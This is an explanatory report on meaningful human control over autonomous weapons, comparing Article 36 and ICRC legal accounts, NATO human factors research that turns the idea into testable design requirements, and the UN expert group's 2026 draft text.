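# Meaningful human control in NATO's human factors research and in the UN debate on autonomous weapons

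## How Article 36 and the ICRC define human control over weapons

Meaningful human control is the requirement that people, not machines, keep real control over a system's important effects. The phrase comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where hardly anyone opposes the idea but there is no agreement on what it requires. Two of the most detailed accounts come from Article 36, a small British campaigning organisation, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of armed conflict.

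An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Even a fairly simple weapon can fit this definition. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) gives the example of sensor-fused shells, which armies already own. After a crew fires the shell over a target area, its sensors search that area for a stored pattern, such as the heat of an armoured vehicle's engine, and the shell strikes the first match. A commander chooses the area and the moment of launch, but nobody chooses the particular vehicle. Article 36 also points out that tractors, lorries and school buses have warm engines.

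Governments discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus. They began with informal expert meetings in 2014 and have met as a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) since 2017. The term in UN documents is "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS).

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, already governs every attack with every weapon. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, set out the duties that matter most here:

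- Distinction: attackers may aim only at combatants, at civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting, and at military objectives.
- Proportionality: they may not attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- Precautions: they must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that keep civilian harm down, and cancel or suspend the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

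All three appear in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. Article 36 of that protocol obliges states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful before they use it. The campaigning organisation Article 36 took its name from this provision, but it does not think national weapon reviews are an adequate answer to autonomy. In *CCW experts meeting on autonomous weapons* (2015), a set of statements to the Geneva delegates, it complained that few states comply, the reviews lack transparency, and reviewers have no agreed way to assess how much human control a lawful weapon needs.

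The Human Factors and Medicine (HFM) Panel of NATO's Science and Technology Organization runs joint research by national experts. It later began to study human control as a problem of designing and testing systems. The experts write the panel's reports, which do not state NATO policy.

### Where the phrase came from

Article 36's *Killer Robots*, a critique of British policy published in April 2013, uses the full phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks". HFM documents date the emergence of "meaningful human control" to the CCW meetings of 2016, which is about three years too late.

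That paper specified "meaningful" human control because of a dispute over British policy. A British defence minister had just promised the House of Lords that weapons would always operate under human control. Yet a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note called it "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, and considered this legal as long as the controlling system assessed the legal principles properly. Article 36 replied that a human always sets some parameters for a mission, and that if this counts as human control, the minister's promise rules out very little. It therefore wanted three further things: adequate information for the operator and the planners about the target area, the reason for suggesting a target, the aims of the mission and the weapon's effects; a positive action by a human to start the attack; and accountability for the outcome.

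The phrase reached Geneva in November 2013, when Article 36 (2013) urged CCW states to concentrate on defining it. The following May, in its *Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems, 13 May 2014* (2014), Article 36 asked for a treaty that would make such control a positive legal obligation. That same year, UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noted in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014) that the idea was already being discussed in intergovernmental, academic and policy forums. In April 2015 Article 36 brought *Killing by machine: key issues for understanding meaningful human control* to the CCW meeting. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) quotes Article 36 as saying that control extends to when, where and how people use weapons, to what or whom they attack, and to the effects.

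Two papers for the April 2016 meeting set out the content of meaningful human control more fully. Richard Moyes, Article 36's managing partner, prepared *Key elements of meaningful human control*, which Article 36 (2016) issued in its own name and in which it says that it coined the phrase. Moyes wrote the other paper, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, with the political scientist Heather Roff (Roff and Moyes, 2016). It places the same elements within a general account of how people control technology.

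### What Article 36 asks for

Both papers start from the same two premises, which together imply that human control is necessary and must be substantial. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts it, without understanding what is happening, does not really have control.

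Critics call the word "meaningful" vague, and Article 36 largely agrees. States still have to define the term, as they would "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient". The organisation does object to "appropriate" because it ties the standard to context, yet the GGE's draft text now uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The definition has to come from the four elements.

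The first element is predictable, reliable and transparent technology. A predictable weapon responds in ways its users can expect. A reliable one seldom fails, and when it does, it avoids the outcomes people most want to prevent. A transparent one works in a way that practical users can understand, and Roff and Moyes add that designers should design for those users rather than for an ideal user in a laboratory. They also want operators to be able to query the system for the goals and reasoning behind its actions.

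The next element is accurate information, without which the earlier ones don't give anyone control. The user has to understand the outcome sought (including the outcomes to avoid), the technology, and the place where it will operate. For example, a commander needs to know what kinds of object will trigger an attack, and whether the warhead throws fragments over a wide radius or sends a narrow projectile into one vehicle. Article 36 treats predictability as mainly a matter of how a technology interacts with a particular environment. A weapon that behaves identically every time can still surprise its user if, for instance, a bus has driven into the area.

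In its 2015 statements, Article 36 names four things that reduce a user's control over a weapon that finds its own targets: a longer period of operation, a wider area, broader target indicators, and more people and objects that fit those indicators. Terrain also matters, it says, because a commander may understand a large stretch of sea better than a small piece of land. But when two environments are equally complex, more area and more time always mean less control.

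The third element is timely human judgement and action, with the possibility of intervention. A person has to bring the information together, decide, and activate the weapon while the information is still accurate. Because information about a place goes out of date, people may also need a way to stop a weapon that runs for a long time. Roff and Moyes say that "timely" could mean anything from picoseconds to days, and that a human or another system or process could intervene. An automatic cut-out is a sensible safety feature, but it seems to count as human control only if a person has set the conditions that trigger it.

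The last element is accountability, which has to cover the commander and also the organisations that build and maintain the weapon and supply the information. Roff and Moyes think accountability locates responsibility after the event and, because people know it will, shapes how they behave beforehand. They note that the law on commanders already depends on control, since a commander answers for failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes only if she had "effective control" over those subordinates. Some writers fear an "accountability gap" in which nobody can properly answer for what an autonomous weapon does. Roff and Moyes think much of the difficulty comes from treating the weapon as an agent. If it is a tool, the person using it is the obvious first person to consider when assigning responsibility.

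The elements apply before, during and after the use of force. Neither paper specifies how much of each is enough, leaving that to political negotiation.

### Why control attaches to the individual attack

Article 36's legal argument depends mostly on the words "over individual attacks", which campaigners and diplomats often drop. The organisation argues that IHL is addressed to human beings. A machine can carry out a process that resembles a legal rule, such as firing only at certain heat patterns, but it does not apply the law. The protocol's rules on precautions refer to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and those people must judge a specific military objective in the circumstances at the time. Article 36 therefore concludes that a machine may not proceed from one attack to the next without a new human legal judgement on each, and that programming the judgement in beforehand does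 not count.

Under this argument, a person would still need to make the judgement even if a weapon could distinguish soldiers from civilians perfectly. The argument is therefore more durable than objections based on current technical limits, which better engineering may remove.

Its weak point, however, is the word "attack". One attack can involve several strikes on several objects, and no treaty limits how far apart these may be or how long the attack may last. Article 36 gives the example of a group of fighting vehicles. If they are close together in an area the commander knows, treating the group as one objective seems reasonable. If the same vehicles are spread over an increasingly large area, about which the commander knows less and less, the legal assessment at some point becomes a fiction, but the law does not specify that point.

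Moyes and Roff worry that autonomy will widen this boundary. In the extreme case, someone could approve a whole operation on its broad expected results even though some of its individual strikes were violations. They therefore require control at the tactical level, the lowest at which anyone has to make a legal judgement, so an order from a strategic headquarters is not enough. This requirement is meant to stop the concept of an attack from expanding. Article 36 is therefore doing more than restating existing law, and does not claim otherwise. It sees human judgement over attacks as part of the law's structure, but thinks that without an explicit rule states could interpret the law as not requiring it.

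For their own purposes, Boulanin and colleagues hold that an attack begins when someone activates the weapon, because from that moment anyone or anything in the area that fits the target profile is in danger. On this reading, the person who activates the weapon has to answer for everything it may find until it stops. Some lawyers hold instead that an attack begins when the weapon detects or selects a target.

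### The ICRC's account

The ICRC has long given two grounds for human control. *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), its paper for the GGE, identifies them as compliance with international law and ethical concern. The 2020 study by Boulanin and colleagues, a joint project of the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), examined what these grounds require in practice. The study is not an official statement of either body, but the ICRC's later proposals have a similar structure.

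The study starts from the premise that the environment triggers an autonomous weapon, so at activation the user does not know the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike. This makes IHL duties hard to carry out. Proportionality requires a person to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, which have no common unit, while the weapon works from sensor data and stored profiles. Circumstances also change, as when a house stops being a military objective because enemy troops have left it. Even when a weapon follows fixed rules, its effects are hard to predict because they depend on what is nearby. Machine learning that alters target selection after activation makes them even harder to predict.

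The experts who met in Stockholm in June 2019 to discuss these problems disagreed about what they show. Some expected better technology to overcome them. Others thought that the law requires judgements from persons whatever a machine can do, which is close to Article 36's view (Moyes was among the participants). Boulanin and colleagues found that the two camps nevertheless agreed on a minimum of three kinds of control:

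- Controls on the weapon's parameters of use, such as the types of target, the task, the duration and area of operation, the effects, and mechanisms for deactivating it or making it fail safely.
- Controls on the environment, such as using the weapon only where there are no civilians, or keeping civilians out while it operates.
- Controls through human–machine interaction, which let the user supervise the weapon and intervene.

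The agreement is useful because states can act on it without first deciding who is right about future technology. But it is weaker than it appears, because the technologists see these measures as a response to limitations that may one day disappear.

The three kinds of control can partly make up for one another. If a weapon attacks only incoming missiles or warships, the user may reasonably assume throughout a short operation that whatever fits the profile is a lawful target. But a bridge is a military objective only while its use or location makes it one, so the user would also need real-time control over the surroundings. Boulanin and colleagues doubt that restrictions on the weapon will generally be enough by themselves, and think that IHL requires human supervision in all but the most static and predictable settings.

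Supervision may be the weakest of the three, though. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, examined air defence systems, which have had automated functions for decades but still have a human take part in or supervise the decision. Their operators have little to do until they suddenly have to act, often with only a couple of seconds to decide, and they struggle to follow what the system is doing. Bode links these problems to the shooting down of civilian airliners and to friendly fire. Giving an operator a veto can therefore formally satisfy a rule about intervention while leaving the operator with very little control.

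In the study, ethical considerations support stricter limits than the law does. If ethics is judged by results, the aim is to reduce unpredictable harm, which the three kinds of control partly achieve. A view concerned with how people decide to kill requires a human to reason about each use of force. Only a person can show mercy when the law would permit a shot, and a weapon that fires when a target matches a profile removes that possibility unless a supervisor has time to intervene. Taken strictly, this view would rule out nearly all autonomous weapons, except perhaps those that shoot down missiles, rockets or drones. The study does not go that far, but it finds the ethical concern most acute where the target is a human being.

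In May 2021 the ICRC turned this reasoning into an official position, which Amoroso and Tamburrini call ground-breaking in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*. The ICRC called for new binding rules that would turn human control into specific prohibitions and conditions of use. The rules would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people. For other autonomous weapons, the ICRC proposed limits on the types of target, on the duration, geographical area and scale of use, and on the situations of use, together with human supervision and the ability to intervene and deactivate in time.

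The ICRC's position was largely the same five years later. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) accepts the GGE's draft as a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiating a treaty in 2027. The ICRC wants states to keep the draft's prohibition on using weapons whose effects they cannot anticipate and limit, which covers much of the first prohibition it proposed in 2021. But the draft does not ban autonomous weapons that target people, and it no longer includes a clause limiting autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. The ICRC proposes wording to add the ban and restore the clause.

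Its case for the ban on targeting people is mostly practical. It finds it difficult to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians and soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It adds that police forces might adopt them and that armed groups and criminals might acquire them. On objects, it gives the example of a civilian bus, which, unlike a tank, can lose its civilian status while carrying troops and regain it before the weapon strikes.

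### What each would forbid and require

Article 36 and the ICRC now propose similar prohibitions. Article 36 first called for a general ban on fully autonomous weapons. Its later paper, *Regulating autonomy in weapons systems*, proposes prohibiting systems that target people and systems that people cannot meaningfully control, and imposing positive duties of control on the rest. The ICRC would ban unpredictable weapons and weapons that target people. Its ban on unpredictable weapons overlaps with Article 36's ban on uncontrollable ones, because unpredictability is one of the main reasons control fails.

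The two definitions differ on the bridge. Suppose enemy columns are crossing it, and a commander who knows the area well wants to send an autonomous weapon against the bridge for ten minutes. The ICRC's restriction to military objectives by nature would forbid this, however much she knows. Article 36's four elements do not clearly rule it out, but they would require her to show that she understands the target, the weapon and the surroundings, that her information is still current, and that someone can stop the attack if necessary.

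Article 36 therefore puts more weight on the judgement of the person who orders the attack. That person must make a new legal assessment for each attack, start it by a deliberate act and answer for the result. The ICRC also expects them to use judgement, and the 2020 study recommends that they be reasonably certain of the weapon's effects and able to limit them. But the ICRC wants treaty rules to rule out the most dangerous choices beforehand, and wants the person to keep the weapon under supervision and within limits of time, area and scale. Neither organisation has specified how large an area or how long a period is too much.

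## How NATO's human factors researchers turned the term into design requirements

Article 36 and the ICRC describe what commanders, lawyers and treaty negotiators should expect of human control. An engineer who has to choose a sensor, lay out a screen or write a test plan needs something more specific. Experts working under NATO's HFM Panel have tried to provide it in three projects. The exploratory team HFM-ET-178 asked what human control consists of. The workshop HFM-322 met in Berlin in October 2021 and published its proceedings in 2023. The task group HFM-330 worked for about four years on putting human control into practice. Its report, *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*, is dated December 2025. The Science and Technology Organization released it on 14 January 2026, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in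 Military AI Systems*.

Many of the same people took part throughout. Michael Boardman of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, for example, co-wrote the exploratory team's main paper, belonged to the task group and co-wrote two later accounts of its thinking. Agreement among these works is therefore not independent confirmation, because one group was developing its own idea.

### A working description and six dimensions

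Boardman and Butcher set out the exploratory team's ideas in a 2019 paper, *An Exploration of Maintaining Human Control in AI Enabled Systems*. They say people have control when they can make "timely, informed choices" that affect what an AI-based system does, with the aim of getting the best possible operational outcome. They call this a "working description" rather than a definition to avoid the political sensitivities around the weapons debate. In Geneva, the definition a state accepts may decide which weapons it can keep. A working description only has to be good enough for designing and testing systems, so it can't settle whether a particular weapon has too little human control.

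The paper also separates two reasons for wanting people involved. It uses "meaningful human control" for the involvement that law and ethics require, and "effective human control" for the involvement that improves performance and reduces risk. The two often coincide, but not always. Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*, give the example of a drug dealer whose attack dog obeys him perfectly. His control is effective but not meaningful in their sense. A well-trained police dog is both effective and under its officer's meaningful control.

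Boardman and Butcher divide human control into six dimensions:

- Freedom of choice: how many of the possible courses of action the user can really choose.
- Ability to influence the system: how far the user can change what it does, either live or by setting limits beforehand.
- Time: whether the user has long enough to take in the information, decide and act.
- Understanding of the situation: whether the user's picture of events is accurate enough for an informed choice.
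- Understanding of the system: how well the user knows its current state, the quality of its information and the reasons for its recommendations.
- Ability to predict: how well the user can foresee the system's behaviour in different circumstances.

Each dimension is a scale. At one extreme, the user can choose any available option, change anything the system does, take as long as she needs, and understand and foresee everything relevant. At the other, she has no options, influence or time, and no understanding of what is happening. Real systems fall between these extremes, and their position can change during a mission, for example when an enemy jams the radio link.

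A good score on one dimension does not necessarily make up for a bad score on another. An operator who understands the battlefield well and has a working abort button still has no control if she has only half a second to use it. In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, Boardman and McNeish connect this problem with "nominal human control", where a person is present mainly to satisfy a policy. That person may take the blame for something she could not influence, becoming what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".

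The six dimensions cover much of the same ground as Article 36's elements but leave out accountability, which the HFM researchers address through command structures and organisational culture. A system could therefore do well on all six even if nobody had decided who is accountable for its mistakes.

### Why the researchers included software that fires nothing

The HFM work covers AI for planning, intelligence and decision support as well as weapons, because its description of control concerns a person's influence over effects. An officer who relies on software to rank threats or sort intelligence reports may order an attack because the software made a mistake she had no way of noticing. The fifth dimension therefore covers whether the user understands where information came from and why the system made a recommendation.

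Flemisch and colleagues mention an officer who must decide whether to shoot down an aircraft on the advice of an AI system. The officer could mistakenly fire at an aircraft that was no threat or hold fire against one that was, and often it becomes clear only afterwards which choice was correct. To analyse such cases, Flemisch and colleagues draw two decision loops side by side, one for the human and one for the machine. Each consists of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, a sequence from the American fighter pilot John Boyd. The machine's loop can run much faster, and they warn that the person may be tempted simply to follow the machine.

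That is a good reason to look beyond weapons, but it makes the subject much larger. A rule about activating a weapon applies to a recognisable event, whereas software may influence a military decision through dozens of small choices about what to show first.

### From dimensions to requirements

Under the task group's revised working description, humans can make informed choices in time to influence AI-based systems, either to produce a desired effect or to "prevent an undesired immediate or future effect on the ...". The earlier version mentioned only good operational outcomes, so this one addresses harm more explicitly. It still does not specify who decides which effects are undesired. Flemisch and colleagues acknowledge that whether an outcome is good or bad depends on the values of whoever is in control, and that other stakeholders may disagree.

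The group then drafted example requirements for each dimension, which Boardman and McNeish reproduce. The examples use "SHALL", which in engineering specifications marks something a system must do. Each begins by assuming that users have appropriate training, and most contain a bracketed value for each project to fill in.

| Dimension | What the system SHALL provide |
|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | "[sufficient freedom of choice]" for users to affect its behaviour |
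| Ability to influence the system | "[sufficient functionality]" to affect its behaviour, and a way to constrain its effects, for instance by time, area or permitted action |
| Time | "[sufficient time]" to understand the situation and the system, predict what it will do, decide and act |
| Understanding of the situation | Information for a "[sufficiently accurate]" understanding of the present situation, and of the likely future one in which the system will act unsupervised |
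| Understanding of the system | Information for a "[sufficiently accurate]" understanding of its current state |
| Ability to predict | Information that lets users predict its behaviour with "[sufficient accuracy]" in the conditions they face |

A further requirement asks for suitable training environments, where staff can learn how the system behaves and where its limits are.

To take an invented example of how a project might fill in the third row, suppose a base wants a defensive gun that engages attack drones unless an operator stops it. In simulator trials, operators need 6 seconds to understand the scene, 4 to check the state of the gun, 3 to work out what it will do next, 5 to decide and 2 to press the button. The project therefore replaces "[sufficient time]" with 20 seconds. But the drones fly at 40 metres a second and the radar detects them at 600 metres, which leaves 15 seconds.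 To deal with the 5-second shortfall, the designers can buy a radar that detects drones at 800 metres, improve the display so that operators need less time, or have someone decide in advance when the gun may fire.

These requirements can be tested, which is the main advance on the earlier accounts. Article 36 asks for "timely" human judgement, whereas a test team can check a requirement of 20 seconds. Boardman and McNeish expect many of the acceptance tests to have real users operate a live or simulated system, and to measure how well both the users and the system perform.

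Some rows are much easier to fill in than others. Seconds are simple to measure, but it is hard to say what number would represent sufficient freedom of choice. That row is also nearly the same as the next one, since both concern the user's power to affect the system's behaviour. Boardman and McNeish say a requirement has to be unambiguous, testable or measurable, and necessary. The examples don't meet that standard until a project replaces the brackets with values, and people who agree on the wording may disagree about those values.

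### Control over a system's whole life

Much of what determines those values happens long before anyone uses the system. In the gun example, the operator's 15 seconds depend on a radar that someone else bought years earlier. The task group therefore adopted a six-stage lifecycle, which Boardman and McNeish describe.

The first stage covers organisational culture, the operational environment, law, policy and doctrine. Politicians and military leaders make decisions at this stage that affect everything after it. They revise those decisions regularly, so a project has to keep checking whether its assumptions still hold.

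Boardman and McNeish think the next stage, design and development, may have the greatest effect on human involvement. Designers study what users need, break the work into tasks and divide them between people and the machine. They should treat the loss of appropriate human involvement as a risk in its own right and reassess it as the design changes. The philosopher Steven Umbrello goes further and argues that control over design is more stringent than control during use, because an operator who can intervene may still not understand why the system is behaving as it does.

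At the third stage, testing and evaluation, teams normally check whether a product meets its specification and the law. The HFM lifecycle adds a formal assessment of whether the human role suits each intended use. Teams also have to test the system alongside the others it will work with, because the combination may behave in ways that no single component does.

Training, rehearsal and mission planning then prepare people for a particular operation. Operators and commanders learn what the system can and can't do, and planners set constraints that reflect the local threat, the surroundings and the law. During mission execution, the fifth stage, people may supervise the system and intervene, or rely on limits on time, place and behaviour they set earlier. They can also change which functions the system performs by itself.

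In the final stage, the debrief, the organisation reviews what happened, including how people used the technology. The review matters most when a system is new, when engineers have retrained its model, or when it moves to a different environment. Staff also need a way to report misuse, ethical concerns and any loss of control.

The stages form a cycle, and a change in policy or on the battlefield can send a system back to design and testing. Boardman and McNeish admit that this is hard during an operation, when the system may have to be reassessed quickly and in the field. They also warn that people may control each system separately and still lose control of the combination. They list both problems for further research, so the lifecycle is more useful for identifying where control can fail than for working out how to restore it quickly.

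### When, by whom and over what

The HFM-330 report divides control in three further ways, according to when people exercise it, who exercises it and what they act on.

Human control can be real-time or prior. In the familiar form of real-time control, a person "on the loop" watches the system and steps in when necessary. Boardman and McNeish write that this may be impossible because an enemy has cut communications, the system has to react too fast, one person has too many machines to watch, or the information is too complex to follow. Prior control may then be the only kind available. Before the system acts, people set its limits, its permitted responses and the conditions for aborting.

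In this account, prior control is meaningful only if the people who set the limits have considered the moral, ethical and legal contingencies that may arise. This is demanding because they have to anticipate situations instead of reacting to them. Accepting prior control on these terms also conflicts with Article 36's view that a legal judgement programmed in beforehand cannot replace one made about each attack.

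A single person or a distributed group may exercise control. Flemisch and colleagues describe a tank in which the commander finds and selects the next target through an independent sight while the gunner aims and fires at the current one. Over a system's life the group becomes far larger and includes legislators, designers, testers and trainers, as the UK also emphasised in its 2020 paper to the GGE. Distributed control is a realistic description of modern military organisations, but the more people share control, the harder it is to say who was responsible for a particular effect.

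The last distinction is between direct and indirect control. In the simplest reading, direct control acts on the system itself, while indirect control works through something else, such as the rules of engagement or a decision to keep the system out of a town. But usage varies, and Flemisch and colleagues treat indirect control as another name for prior control. Their example of direct control is a president in the White House Situation Room who can abort a distant mission while it is under way.

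### Seventeen methods and a bow-tie

The HFM-330 report presents 17 possible methods for achieving human control. According to Nordic Defence Sector, they range from design guidelines and measures of situational awareness to organisational training. One common way to measure situational awareness is to freeze a simulation without warning and ask the operator what is happening. This test could help a project set a value for "[sufficiently accurate]" and then check whether it is met.

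The task group says that no method works everywhere, and hopes that its 17 methods will lead to further research into practical solutions, so they are best read as candidates rather than proven safeguards. The group uses what it calls a holistic bow-tie model to show how methods at different levels affect one another.

Safety engineers in the chemical industry developed bow-tie diagrams to analyse accidents. A dangerous event goes in the middle, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Flemisch and colleagues want designers to use the same layout before anything has gone wrong. Their version has a person and a machine in a critical situation at the centre, the influences that led to it on the left, and what may follow on the right.

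Their example of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018, with a safety driver on board, fits this shape well. The moments before the collision would go in the middle. The driver's complacency would go on the left, along with the design and training decisions that may have encouraged it. The emergency response, the accident investigation and any changes to later cars would go on the right.

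The model then places the person and the machine inside larger and larger systems: a system of systems, an organisation, a society and the Earth, with an extra box for space. Physical, cognitive, ethical and legal layers run across all of these levels. Flemisch and colleagues use the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 to explain why they look beyond an individual machine, such as a gun or a planning tool. Many trading programs contributed to a sudden fall that unfolded too fast for people to manage, and studying one trader and one program would not have explained it.

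The bow-tie diagram is useful as a checklist and a map, but it does not provide a way to measure control. Flemisch and colleagues accept that nobody can yet calculate the points at which a small change tips an organisation and its technology from success into failure. A project team could therefore complete the diagram and still not know whether its operators had enough control.

### How long a system can safely run unattended

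The lack of a measure matters most for prior control, which weakens over time. Flemisch and colleagues argue that the more time passes after an instruction is given, and the more complex the situation, the less anyone can forecast the instruction's results. Eventually, most people would no longer call it control. One remedy they mention is to confine the system to a geographical area, which resembles the limits the ICRC wants in a treaty.

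Christopher Miller, a task group member from the American company SIFT, has suggested a way to measure this weakening. Robotics researchers already used the term "neglect tolerance" for the time a robot can work unattended before its performance becomes unacceptable. Miller's "ethical neglect tolerance" is how long, or how far from expected conditions, a system can run unattended before the estimated chance of an ethical hazard passes an agreed threshold.

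According to Flemisch and colleagues, Miller used the bow and arrow to illustrate the idea. An archer cannot steer an arrow after releasing it, but it lands within seconds, before the scene she aimed at has changed much. The scene has far more time to change when a weapon searches an area for an hour.

Here is an invented example with numbers. Suppose that the estimated chance of an ethical hazard is 0.2% when a patrol drone starts work, and that it rises by 0.1 percentage points for every minute without human attention. After *t* minutes the chance is

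0.2% + (0.1% × *t*).

If the agreed threshold is 1%, the drone reaches it after 8 minutes, and someone has to check on it by then. In a busier district, where the chance rises by 0.4 points a minute, the limit falls to 2 minutes. If conditions differ so much from those in testing that the chance starts at 1.2%, the drone should not run unattended at all.

A project could use a figure like this to write its requirements, because it would show how often an operator has to look at the system and therefore how many systems one person can supervise. It would also put a number of minutes on Article 36's point that longer operation reduces control.

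Miller only suggested the measure, however, and no validation of it seems to have been published. Somebody would still have to define an ethical hazard and justify a threshold of 1% rather than 0.1%. To be 95% confident that the chance of a hazard is below 1%, a test team needs about 300 independent runs without one, all under conditions that match the real operation. For a threshold of 0.1%, it needs about 3,000 runs, and the results can become out of date if the enemy changes tactics.

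## What the UN expert group has put in its draft text

The HFM experts left bracketed blanks for each project to fill in, because a drone gun and a planning tool need different values. Governments in the GGE have also left the amount of human control open, but mainly because they disagree about whether the law needs anything new. The GGE decides by consensus, so a phrase enters the text only if the United States, Russia and Austria all accept it.

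### How "meaningful" became "context-appropriate"

Since 2012 a Pentagon directive has required that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American diplomats preferred this phrase to "meaningful human control". They wanted flexible wording because the right amount of human involvement differs between a missile defence system and a patrol drone. They also cared more about whether force follows a commander's intention than about how closely anyone controls the machine. A homing missile, for example, may hit the pilot's chosen target more reliably because it steers itself.

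Other states wanted the campaigners' phrase, "meaningful human control", in a treaty. In 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating a binding instrument to ensure such control over a weapon's critical functions, meaning selecting and attacking targets. The proposal did not get consensus.

The 11 guiding principles that CCW states endorsed in 2019 contain neither phrase. States agreed that humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons, and that "human–machine interaction" should ensure compliance with international law. This interaction may take place at various stages of the weapon's life, and its quality and extent depend on the operational context and the weapon.

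The UK developed this last idea in its 2020 expert paper, *The human role in autonomous warfare*. Its "sunrise" diagram marks points across a weapon's life where people can exercise control. Amandeep Singh Gill of India, the GGE's chair in 2018, had used a similar arc, running from political direction before development, through research, testing, training and command, to the use of the weapon, the option to abort, and a review afterwards. As in the HFM lifecycle, most of these points come before anyone selects a target. Diplomats could therefore discuss testing and training, as well as the operator's actions, as forms of human control.

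In November 2023 CCW states told the GGE to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", in a decision reprinted by UNODA (2025), the UN's disarmament office. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch disarmament ambassador, chaired the work and described it to a preparatory meeting in September 2026. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* provides an automatic transcript of that meeting. During the second session of 2024 he had proposed a "rolling text", a draft he kept revising as delegations reacted, and the group used it for two and a half years.

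The rolling text called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This phrase combines "appropriate" and "judgement" from the American formula with the "human control" that campaigners wanted. It also resembles "context-appropriate human involvement", which the UK adopted as policy in 2022. Delegates had agreed on the words but were still debating their meaning in September 2025, according to *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025), an account by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks. A year later, during the GGE's last session, two civil society organisations held an event whose title, as listed by UNODA, included the words "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

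### Which weapons the text covers

The control requirement applies only to weapons that count as LAWS. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, described these as functionally integrated combinations of weapons and other technology that could identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counted if a person had set the parameters of its targets, so the sensor-fused shell would qualify even though its stored heat pattern is such a parameter.

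The GGE changed this description before adopting its final report on 4 September 2026. Under the new wording in paragraph 25, the components need only be "operating together", and the combination qualifies if it is "capable of" finding, choosing and attacking a target with fatal results. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari thinks this may cover much more than the old wording. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a target, a second may confirm it and any of several weapons may fire. Each of those components might now count as part of an autonomous weapon, and might need a legal review, merely because it could contribute.

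The report's description also excludes attacks in which the people planning or carrying them out decide the specific target and timing, according to the Japanese news article *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The United Nations transcript of a meeting held a few hours before adoption records In den Bosch explaining how the expert group understood a "specific group of targets". He said that the personnel must have determined the group themselves, for instance by identifying a particular formation. If they give the weapon only a category of target and it finds the members, he explained, it remains a LAWS.

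On this reading, whether the rules apply may depend on how a crew uses the sensor-fused shell. The description covers firing it into a valley to hit whatever armour is there, but may not cover firing it at a particular tank column the crew has located. Article 36's concern about a group of vehicles spread over an ever larger area also applies here, because the chair's explanation doesn't limit how dispersed a formation may be.

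### What people would have to do

The December draft prohibits any use of LAWS in which the effects of an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL". This became paragraph 32 of the draft report that In den Bosch circulated in July 2026. The clause prohibits certain uses of a weapon rather than a type of weapon, so the same drone might be lawful over open sea and unlawful over a market town. IHL already forbids indiscriminate attacks, and the words "as required by IHL" tie the clause to that rule.

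The draft's central requirement is that context-appropriate human judgement and control "is needed to ensure" that the use and effects of LAWS comply with international law. Because this makes control a means of obeying the law, a government that trusted its machines to comply could argue that a particular context called for very little control. Article 36's insistence on a human legal judgement for each attack rules out that argument.

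The draft then lists measures by which states "should" ensure this judgement and control:

- People operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command. A human assesses the legal obligations, particularly the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets, with due regard for ethics.
- Those responsible can adequately anticipate and control the effects, for example by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
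- The system cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission.
- People can deactivate the weapon in time, and/or it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
- The weapon operates within a defined perimeter and only against military objects.

In the July draft, the requirement and four measures made up paragraph 36(a)–(d). The ICRC urged states to keep this level of detail. The measures cover much of what the ICRC and SIPRI had recommended, but they give no numbers. The "and/or" in the fourth measure also weakens it, because a weapon that nobody can recall would comply if it shut itself down after an hour.

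Human Rights Watch wants states to go further and expressly prohibit weapons that operate without meaningful human control. A state that neglects a measure it "should" take has not necessarily used an illegal weapon, whereas under an express prohibition the lack of control would itself make the weapon illegal.

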